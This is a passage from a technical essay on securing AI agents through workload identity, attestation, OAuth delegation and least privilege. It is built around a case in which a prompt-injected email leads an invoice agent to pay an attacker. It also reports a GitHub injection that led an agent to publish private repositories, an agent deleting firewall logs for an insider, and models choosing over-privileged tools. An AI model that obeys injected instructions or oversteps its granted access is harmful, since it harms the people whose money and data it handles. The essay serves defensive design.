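4. The helper gets the properties of that process from the operating system, or from whatever software started the container, and compares them with the registered ones.
5. If they match, the harness receives an identity document, usually a certificate. The document is short-lived, and SPIRE renews it automatically.

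*Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains that the helper must be on the same machine as the processes it identifies, because it responds to any process that sends a request. A rogue program on that machine can also send a request, but it won't have the properties required to receive the invoice agent's name.

How much this proves about an agent depends on where its parts are. If the system prompt is inside the container image and the administrator registered the image's hash, an edited prompt will fail step 4. If the harness loads the prompt from a database, the check won't detect the edit. The model usually runs on another company's servers, which the check doesn't cover.

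*AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol, accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for fixed infrastructure, but argues that it needs too much dedicated machinery and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents. The complaint about speed is plausible for a sub-agent that lasts two seconds and less so for one that works for several minutes. The payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production, according to *AI Identity*, but the method for using a SPIFFE identity to authenticate a program to an OAuth server is still an IETF draft (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

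### Mutual TLS and key-bound tokens

TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the user then logs in some other way. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates. When the harness connects to the payment system, each side checks that an authority it accepts has signed the other's certificate. Each side also signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the private key matching its certificate, so someone who steals only the certificate can't impersonate its owner.

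The Five Eyes agencies recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents and from agents to services. TLS authenticates a connection but leaves no signed record of the individual requests sent over it. It therefore does not ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later deny having made a request, although the agencies say it does.

Kasselman and colleagues point out that the gateways and load balancers between a large company's systems often end one TLS connection and open another. The payment system then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

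Two IETF standards offer similar protection for access tokens by tying each token to a key, so a thief who finds a copy of the token in a log file can't use it.

RFC 8705, from 2020, uses mutual TLS. The authorisation server puts a hash of the harness's certificate into the token. The payment system compares this with a hash of the certificate on the current connection and refuses the request if they differ.

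RFC 9449, from 2023, works without mutual TLS. The harness creates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the token. With every request, the harness sends a short signed statement containing the request's type and destination address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The payment system checks the signature against the key identified in the token. It can also reject a number it has seen before, so that an eavesdropper can't send the same request again.

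The signed statement in RFC 9449 does not cover the body of the request, where the account number would be. Kasselman and colleagues describe HTTP message signatures, which also cover a hash of the body. If a gateway altered the account number in transit, the signature would no longer be valid. These signatures would not protect Dana's company from the attacker's email, because the harness itself would sign a request containing the wrong number.

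An attacker who has taken over the server can also use the key there without copying it. Keeping the key in a security chip stops the attacker from copying it for later use elsewhere.

### Checking at login and checking at each request

An ordinary application checks a user's identity at login and relies on that check for the rest of the session. The Five Eyes agencies want agents to provide a new cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.

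One example of the danger of relying on permissions decided at start-up is an agent that sorts customer support requests. The organisation connects a scheduling component made by another company and gives it broad access at start-up without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on the original permissions, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a new check each time, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

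A fresh proof with each call shows that whoever holds the agent's key made that call just now. An attacker who has taken over an open session without getting the key will fail at the next call. Checking the proof also gives the company a chance to reconsider the agent's access, for example if the agent has come under suspicion since the last decision. The service has to make a new decision each time, because if it verifies the signature and then applies a stored decision, it will miss such changes.

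A fresh proof also does not show why the agent made the call. *aiAuthZ* (2026) observes that existing schemes tie identity to a workload, a session, a token or a tool's definition, and proposes authenticating each tool call against the person who most recently authorised the session. In the earlier example that person is Dana, so the payment to the attacker would be attributed to Dana.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

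An attacker who injects instructions into an email can tell the agent to reveal its password as easily as to make a payment. The surest defence is to keep the password out of the model's context, since a model can't repeat text it has never received. Kasselman and colleagues make this an absolute requirement in their draft.

The model can propose a payment without holding the credential. The harness passes the call to a credential broker, a separate service that stores secrets and obtains short-lived tokens. The broker adds the token to the call, the payment system processes the request, and only the result returns to the model's context.

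In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their company's open-source platform, which builds this separation into its architecture. When Dana opens a conversation with an agent, Agyn starts a group of containers for that conversation alone. One container runs the agent process that communicates with the model, and each MCP server gets its own container, with separate files and processes. Agyn puts each secret only into the container that needs it, so the payment system's password would be only in the payment tool's container. The containers share only a local network connection.

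Every agent also receives a new certificate when its containers start. The agent uses it to open a mutual TLS connection to the platform's gateway, which passes the agent's identity to each service behind it. Rules limit each agent to the services it needs. Agyn stops the containers and deletes the agent's network identity after a period of inactivity, five minutes by default. The files and conversation history remain, and Dana's next message starts new containers with the old files attached.

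On Agyn, one conversation may involve several identities in succession. This helps access control, because a thief can do little with an old certificate. But an auditor who wants to follow Dana's conversation through the day has to link the certificates by some other identifier.

Benkovich and Valkov claim that under this design even a compromised model "cannot leak credentials". They ran no attacks to test this, and their evaluation is a table comparing Agyn's features with those of four competing platforms. The design does seem sound for stored secrets, but it can't protect a password that the agent finds in an old email from a colleague to Dana. A hijacked model could also make payments without the payment system's password if it can call the payment tool.

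### Attesting the model, the tools and the prompt

Attestation is signed evidence of what software is running and in what environment. SPIRE's check on a process is a limited form of attestation. The Five Eyes agencies want agents to prove that they are running "expected and unmodified code", which should presumably include the model and the prompt.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a way to verify what an agent is running when it sends requests to another organisation. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which issues identity tokens to its agents. A token can state the agent's approved model and tools and a hash of its approved system prompt. Every request must carry a signed report of what the agent is running at that moment, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token.

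They tested the idea in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack, each tried 75 times across five models. A panel of AI judges decided whether each attack had been stopped. These are some of the results, as the percentage of attempts stopped:

| Attack | No defence | With identity and certificate checks | With attestation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Model replaced | 0 | 0 | 100 |
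| Tool replaced with a malicious version | 79 | 81 | 100 |
| System prompt altered | 27 | 27 | 100 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 52 | 52 |

The identity checks did not stop attacks that replaced the model or altered the prompt, because the agent's key and certificate were still genuine. (For the altered prompt, Nguyen and Husain worked out the middle figure from the design rather than measuring it.) With no defence in place, the attacks that failed did so mostly because the model refused to carry them out. Replacing the model removed that protection, since the substitute did the job it was given.

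The full system, which also limits what each tool call may do, stopped 84% of attacks, compared with 43% without any defence. For the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain ran at every stage, the figures were 80% and 40%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before.

The perfect scores for attestation are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers swapped the model, and the check compared it with the approved one, so the check could hardly fail. The simulation also ran in a single process and compared the values directly, without the signed reports that the released software uses. It identified tools by their module and function names, so an attacker who changed the code but kept the names would apparently have passed. The reports also come from the machine that runs the agent, so an attacker who controls that machine can make it report the approved model and prompt while it runs something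 else. Hardware that measures the software independently would help, but Nguyen and Husain haven't built that part.

The checks add very little delay. For a request with one tool call, together they took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, mostly to verify signatures, while a call to a model often takes seconds. Performance under heavy load was not measured.

### Signing a record of behaviour

In AEGIS, a system for shared supercomputers, Li and colleagues use "attestation" to mean signing a record of what an agent has done, rather than of what software it consists of.

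Before the agent starts, AEGIS gives it a profile of permitted behaviour that specifies, among other things, which files it may open, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A user can write the profile, or a language model can derive it from a description of the task. A monitor in the operating system then records when the agent opens files, reads or writes data, connects to the network or launches a program. Once a second, the monitor signs a batch of these records and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the records with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

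In tests on real hardware, AEGIS caught four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, typically after half a second, mostly because the researchers launched the attacks halfway between two scheduled reports. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, though these contained only 42 actions in total. The verifier used less than 0.06% of processor time. The monitor slowed file operations by 24% to 28% in a worst-case test consisting only of file operations, but the overall overhead was about 1% in simulations of more typical work with ten agents.

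The evidence for AEGIS is weak because it comes from four attacks written by the system's own designers. One of these attacks, through a compromised tool, escaped the behavioural rules in a controlled test, and AEGIS caught it only with an optional list of known injection patterns. AEGIS also detects violations after they begin, and 50 to 519 bytes had typically left the machine by the time it did. That is a negligible part of a genomics dataset but more than enough to contain a password or a supplier's bank details.

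Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the profile, and a profile for Dana's agent would have to allow payments.

### Approved software, wrong action

Attestation can show what an agent is running, but it can't predict how the agent will behave. Dana's agent has the same approved model, tools and prompt before and after it reads the attacker's email, so it would pass attestation both times. This is why attestation made no difference to prompt injection in ATI's tests.

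A company that knows a conventional program's code can predict much of its behaviour, because a program that passed its tests will usually treat the same input the same way again. Code is a less reliable guide when an agent runs on a language model. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out that the same query can produce different outputs, and that a small or irrelevant change in the context can alter what an agent does in ways that are hard to predict. Each week's mailbox gives Dana's agent a context that nobody has tested.

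Attestation is still useful for connecting a test to a deployment. If the company has measured how often its agent accepts false bank details, a matching attestation is evidence that the measurement applies to the deployed agent. When the model changes, the attestation should stop matching, and the company can rerun the tests before letting the agent make payments. Kang and colleagues recommend retesting after every model change and scoring the agent on what it does rather than what it says it will do.

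The evidence is weakest for the model itself. A company that rents its model can check the name it asked for, but it usually can't inspect what is running on the provider's servers. OpenAI, itself a provider, advises security teams to find out what evidence the platform's operator can give them.

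## Delegation: acting for a person and through other agents

Certificates and attestation can establish which program is calling the payment system, but not whose authority it is using. Dana's agent could act with Dana's authority, its own, or a combination of the two. The choice affects what the agent can do and what an auditor can find out later.

### Three ways to act

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, one party receives another's rights within a defined context and is indistinguishable from the other party in that context. An agent impersonates Dana if it logs in with Dana's password, or if it has its own token but the token names only Dana. Impersonation can still have limits, because the token may cover only a few operations or expire after one use.

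In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity. Dana passes some rights to it, and the systems it calls can identify both the agent and the person it represents.

An agent can also act in its own name, with rights the company has assigned to it directly, which is called autonomous authority. This suits a job that matches invoices to orders every night while nobody is logged in.

The three arrangements leave different records of the same payment:

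| Arrangement | Entry in the payment log | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Dana paid 8,400 euros | Whether Dana or the agent made the payment |
| Delegation | invoice-agent paid 8,400 euros for Dana | Why the agent made it |
| Autonomous authority | invoice-agent paid 8,400 euros | Who asked for it, if anyone did |

Impersonation is the worst of these for Dana. If the agent paid an attacker, the log would attribute the payment to Dana alone, and Dana would have to explain it. Impersonation also makes it harder for a zero-trust system's policy engine to detect unusual behaviour on Dana's account, because usual behaviour is hard to define when a person and a program share an account.

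A good audit record covers more than delegation. OpenAI wants audit evidence to connect the person who started the work to the agent's running process, the task, the action and its effect. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the IETF, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe that existing audit systems tend to capture isolated events and do not consistently represent delegation or what the user intended.

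Tobin South and colleagues argued early for explicit delegation in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They proposed one token for the user's identity, one for the agent's, and a third recording what the user had delegated. South's later paper for the OpenID Foundation, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, listed delegated authority among the long-term problems that existing standards had not yet solved.

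### The intersection rule

An agent acting for a user should be able to do only what the user may do, the agent may do, and the task requires. In set notation, where ∩ means "what the sets have in common":

effective authority = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's grant

Suppose the company has approved the agent to read invoices and submit payments of any size, and Dana has asked it to pay this week's invoices. The rule then gives these results:

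| Operation | Dana's rights | Agent's rights | Task's grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a new invoice for 8,400 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay a new invoice for 12,000 euros | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Open Dana's payslip | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Pay a disputed invoice from last year | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Without the first set, Dana could get around the 10,000-euro limit by asking the agent. Without the second, the company would have no limits of its own on the agent, so an overly broad task grant could let the agent open Dana's payslip. Without the third, the agent could pay any invoice on file up to Dana's limit, including the disputed one.

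The compiler in Hardy's confused deputy story could write to any file that either it or its user was entitled to change, which is roughly the union of their rights. Limiting it to the intersection would have protected the billing records, but it would also have broken the compiler, because no user had the right to write the usage statistics it collected. The intersection rule therefore suits what a program does for its user, and the program needs separate authority for its own housekeeping. Someone still has to specify which requests fall into each category, which was Hardy's original difficulty.

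The attacker's email succeeds because Dana, the agent and the task all have authority to pay an invoice for 8,400 euros to whatever account number is on the supplier's record. A narrower task grant could exclude changes to that record, but how narrow to make it is a matter of least privilege.

### The agent that deleted the firewall logs

The rule does better on the Five Eyes scenario in which an insider outside the IT group asks a patching agent for a patch and also gets it to delete the firewall logs. The insider has no right to delete logs, and a grant to install a patch would not cover deleting them. Two of the three sets exclude the deletion, so the intersection does too.

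The insider probably has no right to install software on every company device either, so a strict intersection would also block the patch, and the agent would be useless to most of the staff. The organisation can avoid this by creating a separate right to request an approved patch. An ordinary employee could hold that right, and the agent would install the patch under its own authority. Nobody outside the IT group would have the right to request log deletion.

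A firewall administrator with something to hide is a harder case. The administrator is allowed to delete logs, the agent is able to, and if the organisation derives the task's permissions from the prompt, they will include the deletion. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend holding every request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it, and running agents in an environment that has no write access to logs. Both controls would help here, and the second works regardless of who makes the request.

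Recording the delegation without enforcing the intersection would have identified the insider but would not have stopped the deletion. Identifying the insider also depends on keeping the record where the agent cannot delete it.

### Token exchange, step by step

RFC 8693 gives companies a standard way to put delegation into a token. Dana's agent would use it like this:

1. Dana logs in, and the harness receives a token that identifies Dana. In the exchange this is the subject token.
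2. The harness obtains a second token that identifies the agent, using the agent's own certificate or key. This is the actor token.
3. The harness sends both to the authorisation server. It specifies the service it wants to call and the scope it needs.
4. The authorisation server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Dana's token can help with the decision, since it may contain a field called "may_act" that names a party eligible to do so.
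5. If the answer is yes, the server issues a new token for the payment system.
6. The harness, or a credential broker on its behalf, presents the new token with each payment call.

The contents of the new token might look like this, leaving out the server's signature:

```
{
  "iss":   "company-login",
  "sub":   "dana",
  "act":   { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud":   "payment-system",
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:submit",
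  "exp":   1796393700
}
```

The issuer, "iss", is the company's authorisation server. The subject, "sub", is Dana, whose rights the agent is using. The "act" field identifies the agent as the acting party. The audience, "aud", is the only service that should accept the token. The scope permits two operations. The expiry time, given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 14:15 UTC on Friday 4 December 2026. If the server issued the token at 14:10, a thief would have at most five minutes to use it.

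The token does not include the 10,000-euro limit. Each service defines its own scopes, and "payments:submit" has no field for an amount, so the payment system has to look up Dana's limit. The token also does not identify the task. OpenAI suggests starting with a task token tied to the agent's process and the user who made the request, then exchanging it for narrower credentials that each cover one resource and one action.

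The exchange can produce delegation only if the request includes an actor token, which is optional. If the harness leaves it out, the new token names only Dana, and the agent is impersonating Dana, which the standard permits. Even when the harness supplies an actor token, Jones and colleagues let the authorisation server decide whether the new token names both Dana and the agent. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still be unable to tell from its logs whether an employee or an agent acted.

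In a token exchange, a request for several scopes at several services covers every combination, so an agent that needs to read from one system and write to another is asking to read and write in both. The standard also lets the authorisation server skip checking which program is making the request. If the server skips this check, anyone with a stolen subject token can exchange it for further tokens.

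### How MCP handles authorisation

MCP applies OAuth to the connection between the harness and a tool server. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification describes a flow that would work like this for Dana's invoicing tools:

1. The harness contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request, and its reply should specify the scopes required.
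2. The harness looks up which authorisation server the MCP server uses and identifies itself there.
3. The harness opens Dana's browser, and Dana approves the access.
4. The authorisation server sends back a one-time code, which the harness trades for an access token. It has to present a secret it generated beforehand, so an attacker who intercepts the code cannot use it.
5. The harness sends the token with every request. The MCP server must check that the authorisation server issued the token for this particular MCP server.

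If the agent later attempts something outside the token's scope, the MCP server should refuse and list the missing scopes. The harness then asks for a new token that combines these with the scopes it had already requested. This saves Dana from approving the same things repeatedly, but an agent's access tends to grow during a session as a result.

The July version added some protection for agents that use many servers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the harness must now check the issuer whenever an authorisation response names one. Without this check, an attacker who runs one authorisation server could trick the harness into sending that server a code issued by a legitimate one.

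Authorisation is optional for MCP servers, and a server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment instead of following this flow.

### Why a server must not pass a token on

An MCP server often needs to call another system to do its job. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the simplest method, forwarding the token that the harness sent, so the server has to obtain a separate token for the other system.

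If the invoicing server forwarded Dana's token, the payment system would have to accept a token issued for a different service. An attacker who compromised any service that accepts the token could then use it at all the others. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding can make the logs misleading, because the payment system may record the request under an identity other than the server's. Forwarding can also bypass rate limits and other controls that depend on a token's audience.

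The same guidance describes a confused deputy attack that exploits consent a user has already given. Suppose an MCP server connects many different agents to an outside accounting service but uses one client ID for all of them. Dana approves the connection once, and the accounting service stores a cookie in Dana's browser to record the approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server and sends Dana a link. When Dana clicks it, the accounting service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the MCP server's authorisation code goes to the attacker, who can then use the accounting service as Dana. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask for consent separately for each client.

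Token exchange is one way to obtain the separate token. The MCP server presents the token it received as the subject token and identifies itself as the actor. The new token can record that the server is acting for Dana after a request from the invoice agent.

### The IETF draft on agents

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues also relies on OAuth. It describes how existing standards for workload identity and authorisation apply to agents and where they have gaps, without defining a new protocol. The last version under its authors' own names is dated 6 July 2026. The IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, then adopted the draft and by September had replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The text now belongs to the group, which can still change any of it before it becomes a standard.

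OAuth has several kinds of token but no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across them, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026). A payment system that reads the "act" field correctly in one kind of token may not find it in another. The proposal was an individual draft when it appeared in April, so no working group had adopted it.

### Chains of agents

Suppose the invoice agent starts a mail agent to search Dana's mailbox, and the mail agent starts a document agent to read an attached PDF. Each agent should pass on at most what it has received, so authority can only shrink along the chain. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, express this as another intersection. The last agent's authority must lie within what all the grants along its path have in common:

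| Grant | Operations |
|---|---|
| Dana to invoice agent | Read mail, read attachments, read invoices, submit payments |
| Invoice agent to mail agent | Read mail, read attachments |
| Mail agent to document agent | Read attachments |

If a hijacked mail agent tried to grant the document agent the right to submit payments, the grant would have no effect, because the mail agent never had that right. Khan and Syed also prohibit an agent from combining delegation paths, so a document agent that works for two parents cannot add one parent's rights to the other's.

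An ordinary bearer token does not enforce any of this. If the invoice agent hands its token to the mail agent, the mail agent can submit payments as well. The invoice agent could exchange the token for a narrower one first, but it would have to contact the authorisation server for every sub-agent. Whether the new token is narrower would also depend on that server's policy, since RFC 8693 permits a narrower scope but does not require one.

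RFC 8693 tokens can record a delegation chain by nesting one "act" field inside another, with the current actor outermost. When deciding whether to grant access, the payment system must consider only the current actor and the token's top-level fields; the earlier agents are "informational only". The standard also doesn't require a signature for each step. An anonymous write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, argues that a dishonest agent might therefore be able to get a false history recorded.

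### Tokens that can only get narrower

Macaroons, a token format that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced in 2014, let any holder narrow a token's permissions before passing it on. The holder adds a restriction, called a caveat, to the token without contacting the issuer, and nobody who receives the token afterwards can remove it.

The format uses a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a text into a short code. Anyone who has the key and the text can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The payment system keeps a secret root key K and issues a token with the identifier *id* and this signature:

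s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

To limit the token to payments of up to 10,000 euros, the issuer writes that restriction as caveat c₁ and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The invoice agent receives *id*, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. Before passing the token to a sub-agent, it adds the caveat "read only" as c₂ and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). The sub-agent receives *id*, both caveats and s₂.

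When the sub-agent uses the token, the payment system recomputes the series from K and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. The sub-agent cannot remove "read only" because doing so would require s₁, which it never received and cannot calculate from s₂.

This gives a firm guarantee about the token, but it doesn't prevent the invoice agent from giving a sub-agent the wider version by mistake, or a thief from using a stolen macaroon within its caveats. The caveats also don't record who added them, so they are a poor substitute for an audit trail. Checking a macaroon requires the root key, which a company would not want to share with many services. Some later formats, such as Biscuit, avoid this problem by using public-key signatures.

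Narrowing permissions at each delegation also only partly contains a hijacking, because text still travels back up the chain to agents with more permissions. The mail agent can't make payments, but it reads the attacker's email and reports the new account number to the invoice agent, which can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can affect the first. They would forbid agents from starting unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants.

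### Agent-ZTA

Agent-ZTA, which Khan and Syed published in November 2026, deals with agents that become less trustworthy after delegation. In a chain from a user through agents A and B to agent C, an attacker may compromise A while C's credential remains valid. A service that checks only C will allow the request. The problem can also start with C, when it reads something malicious and A relies on its answer.

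The model separates two sets of permissions. D is the most an agent may do under the grants along its path. E is what it may do now, given the system's current information about the agents involved. E always lies within D, so a security report can remove permissions and a recovery can restore them, but neither can add permissions outside D.

For each request, a policy decision point outside the language model works through these steps:

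1. It verifies the requesting agent and the path of delegation.
2. It refuses any operation outside D.
3. It selects the earlier agents whose condition matters for this operation. The company's policy might make A's condition relevant to writing but not to reading.
4. It collects the latest accepted security reports on those agents and on this branch of the work. If a required report is missing or too old, it refuses.
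5. It applies the branch's current mode, which can be normal, restricted or "jail", along with the other rules. A branch in jail might be able to read approved diagnostic material and do nothing else.

An enforcement point then carries out the decision, and the next request starts again from step 1.

Khan and Syed work through six cases in which C originally has permission to read and write:

| Situation | Decision |
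|---|---|
| All agents normal | C may read and write |
| A degraded | C may read but not write |
| Required report on A missing or out of date | Writing refused |
| C has read untrusted input, and its branch goes into jail | Writing refused on that branch, and other branches continue |
| An agent outside the chain degraded | No change |
| Writing outside the original grant | Refused, whatever the state of the agents |

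Khan and Syed deduce these results from their rules. The security properties follow almost directly from the definitions, because an intersection cannot contain anything missing from one of the sets being intersected. They built no working system, ran no attacks and measured no delays, and they acknowledge that an existing type of system might do as well if configured properly.

For Dana, the useful idea is confinement to a branch. If a monitor reported that the mail agent had read a suspicious message about one supplier, the company could suspend that supplier's payment and let the others go ahead. But Agent-ZTA doesn't include the monitor, so if nothing recognises the attacker's email as suspicious, every agent stays "normal" and the payment goes through. Somebody also has to decide which agents' conditions matter for which operations. A policy that is too broad will block legitimate work,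 and one that is too narrow will miss the agent that caused the problem.

### Consent to agents the user never saw

When Dana approves the invoice agent, the mail and document agents do not exist yet, so the consent screen cannot list them. The "may_act" field in Dana's token cannot list them either if the harness generates their names at runtime. It is unclear whether Dana has agreed to let these agents read the mailbox.

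The company could treat the sub-agents as part of the invoice agent, so that one approval covers them all. This is reasonable if they run on the same server and the same developer controls them, but much less so if the invoice agent uses an outside translation agent. The company could instead ask Dana to approve each new agent, but Dana would soon start approving requests without reading them. InfoQ (2026) reports that repeated prompts are already a major complaint among companies that use MCP.

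A third approach moves the decision from Dana to the employer's identity provider, the system staff use to log in to everything else. Model Context Protocol defines this in an optional extension, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. Dana logs in once. The harness then asks the identity provider for a signed statement about Dana for a particular MCP server, and the identity provider checks the company's policy before issuing it. The harness exchanges the statement for an access token at that server's authorisation server. Atlassian supports the extension in a private beta, where an administrator can approve a client such as Claude centrally and employees never see a separate Atlassian consent screen.

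In a workplace, it seems right for an administrator to make this decision, since the invoices and the money belong to the company and Dana was poorly placed to judge an MCP server. But the identity provider's decision covers only which servers the harness may reach on Dana's behalf. The flow has no step for approving sub-agents or tasks, so the original question remains. It also doesn't help a private individual, who has no administrator to make the decision.

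*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026), another individual draft, proposes combining evidence of the user's consent with a record of delegation over several steps. A service at the end of the chain could then check what the user had agreed to.

### Delegation between organisations

Suppose Dana's agent needs proof of delivery before it pays, and asks a freight company's agent to confirm a shipment. The freight agent has to see the order, which is in a database at Dana's company. The freight agent might also pass the question to an agent at the subcontractor that drove the lorry.

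Dana's company has never registered either agent and cannot inspect them. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, explains that existing mechanisms assume only a few steps of delegation within a single trust domain (a group of systems that rely on the same authority for identities). These mechanisms don't adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly across organisations.

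Existing tools can handle part of this example. Dana's company could issue a macaroon that permits reading one order for ten minutes. However many agents handled the token, it would come back to the company's own database, which could check its caveats. The company would know that somebody had read the order with a token issued to the freight company, but not necessarily who.

The reverse direction is more difficult. If Dana's agent asks the freight company to redirect a shipment, the freight company has to decide whether to accept another firm's word that Dana may order this. The two firms need to agree on whose signatures count, what each permission means and how Dana's employer will report that she has left. Large business partners can settle this by contract, but an agent that finds a new supplier has no contract to rely on.

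Reece's August 2026 draft describes the problem and lists requirements, but doesn't offer a solution. NIST's demonstration project won't provide one soon either, because it covers only agents and systems that one organisation controls.

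## Least privilege when the steps are not known in advance

The intersection rule for delegation requires a list of what the task permits. Someone has to write that list, usually before the agent has worked out how to do the job.

Least privilege would give the agent only the access rights its task needs. The shortfall from this ideal is a difference between two sets:

excess privilege = rights granted − rights needed

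A company can look up the rights it has granted, and it can work out which rights a conventional program needs by reading the code. An agent's needs, however, depend on a plan that doesn't exist when the company issues the token and that changes as the agent reads. On a quiet Friday, Dana's agent may need only the invoicing system. If an invoice has no order number, the agent may have to search the mailbox, and if a supplier has moved, it may have to correct an address. *SkillScope* (2026), which studies the packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, points out that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another.

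Even after the task is finished, there may be no single set of rights that it required. The agent might have found the missing order number in either the mailbox or the purchasing database, so the rights it needed depend on which one it used.

### Forty operations, four of them needed

Suppose the company connects Dana's agent to systems that offer 40 operations, and this week's task uses four: list invoices, read an invoice, search the mailbox and submit a payment. The agent's access to the other 36 is excess privilege.

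Operations can also do harm in combination. Forty operations make 780 pairs. Most are harmless, but an agent that can read a mailbox and send mail can forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. A reviewer who approved operations one at a time would probably pass both. OpenAI therefore wants security teams to test combinations as well as single capabilities, and gives the example of a command line paired with unrestricted network access.

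Removing the 36 unneeded operations cuts the number of operations by 90% and the number of pairs by over 99%, to six. But one of those six is searching the mailbox and submitting a payment, the pair that the attacker's email exploits.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a real setup with similar numbers. A coding assistant connects through an MCP server to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. With an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. An instruction planted in a public repository reportedly got an agent with this kind of access to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents.

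A token restricted to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve a different repository.

### How much excess agents have

Excess privilege was common before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

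Language models also tend to choose tools with more privilege than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice between lower- and higher-privilege tools, after checking that the lower-privilege tool could do the job. Across 544 scenarios, six of the eleven models chose more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. *FORTIS* (2026) also found over-privilege in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. In one recurring pattern, a model asked to handle several items chose a tool that covered many resources at once, although it could have used a single-item tool repeatedly.

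An agent's settings can also misrepresent its actual access. *AuthorityLens* (2026) compared 13 configurations of three coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI) on 599 possible outcomes. OpenCode's "Plan" and "Build" modes have different stated permissions, yet gave the same result on every outcome. None of these studies counts the unused rights of agents that companies use daily, so the size of the problem there remains unclear.

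### Fixed roles and narrow scopes

The simplest limit is a fixed role. Dana's company could define an "accounts payable agent" role with all 40 operations and review it once a year. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of how broad such grants become: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Companies settled for role-based permissions for human staff because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). That reason is weaker for an agent, because its task arrives as text that a program can process.

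Narrower scopes for each tool are an improvement. The company could issue one token for reading invoices, another for submitting payments, and none for payroll. But a scope usually specifies an operation without restricting its arguments. "Submit payments" covers every supplier, account number and amount that the payment system accepts.

### Time-limited grants on request

An agent can instead start with few permissions and request more as it needs them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use, and withdrawing extra permissions as soon as a sub-task ends. This gives an attacker less time to exploit a permission, but even a short window can be long enough to make a payment, which takes only a second.

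Someone also has to answer the permission requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Having another agent answer them may not help. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that agents operating mobile phones systematically granted too much access in response to ordinary permission pop-ups, although models varied considerably.

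Parkinson and colleagues propose to put a price on extra authority, a scheme they call elastic least privilege. The agent's owner sets a small baseline that the agent always has and an outer limit on what it may request. Anything in between is a lease that expires. The agent pays for its leases by the minute from a budget that slowly refills, and when the budget runs out, the program that issues credentials withdraws them all. The price is:

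cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w over all current leases)

Here *w* is the power of a lease, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination.

The main forbidden combination comes from the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline that says a single session may not have all three of these properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A session with one of these properties has *s* = 1.5, and a session with two has *s* = 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, regardless of the agent's remaining budget. Giving a right back does not remove the property, because what the agent has read stays in its context.

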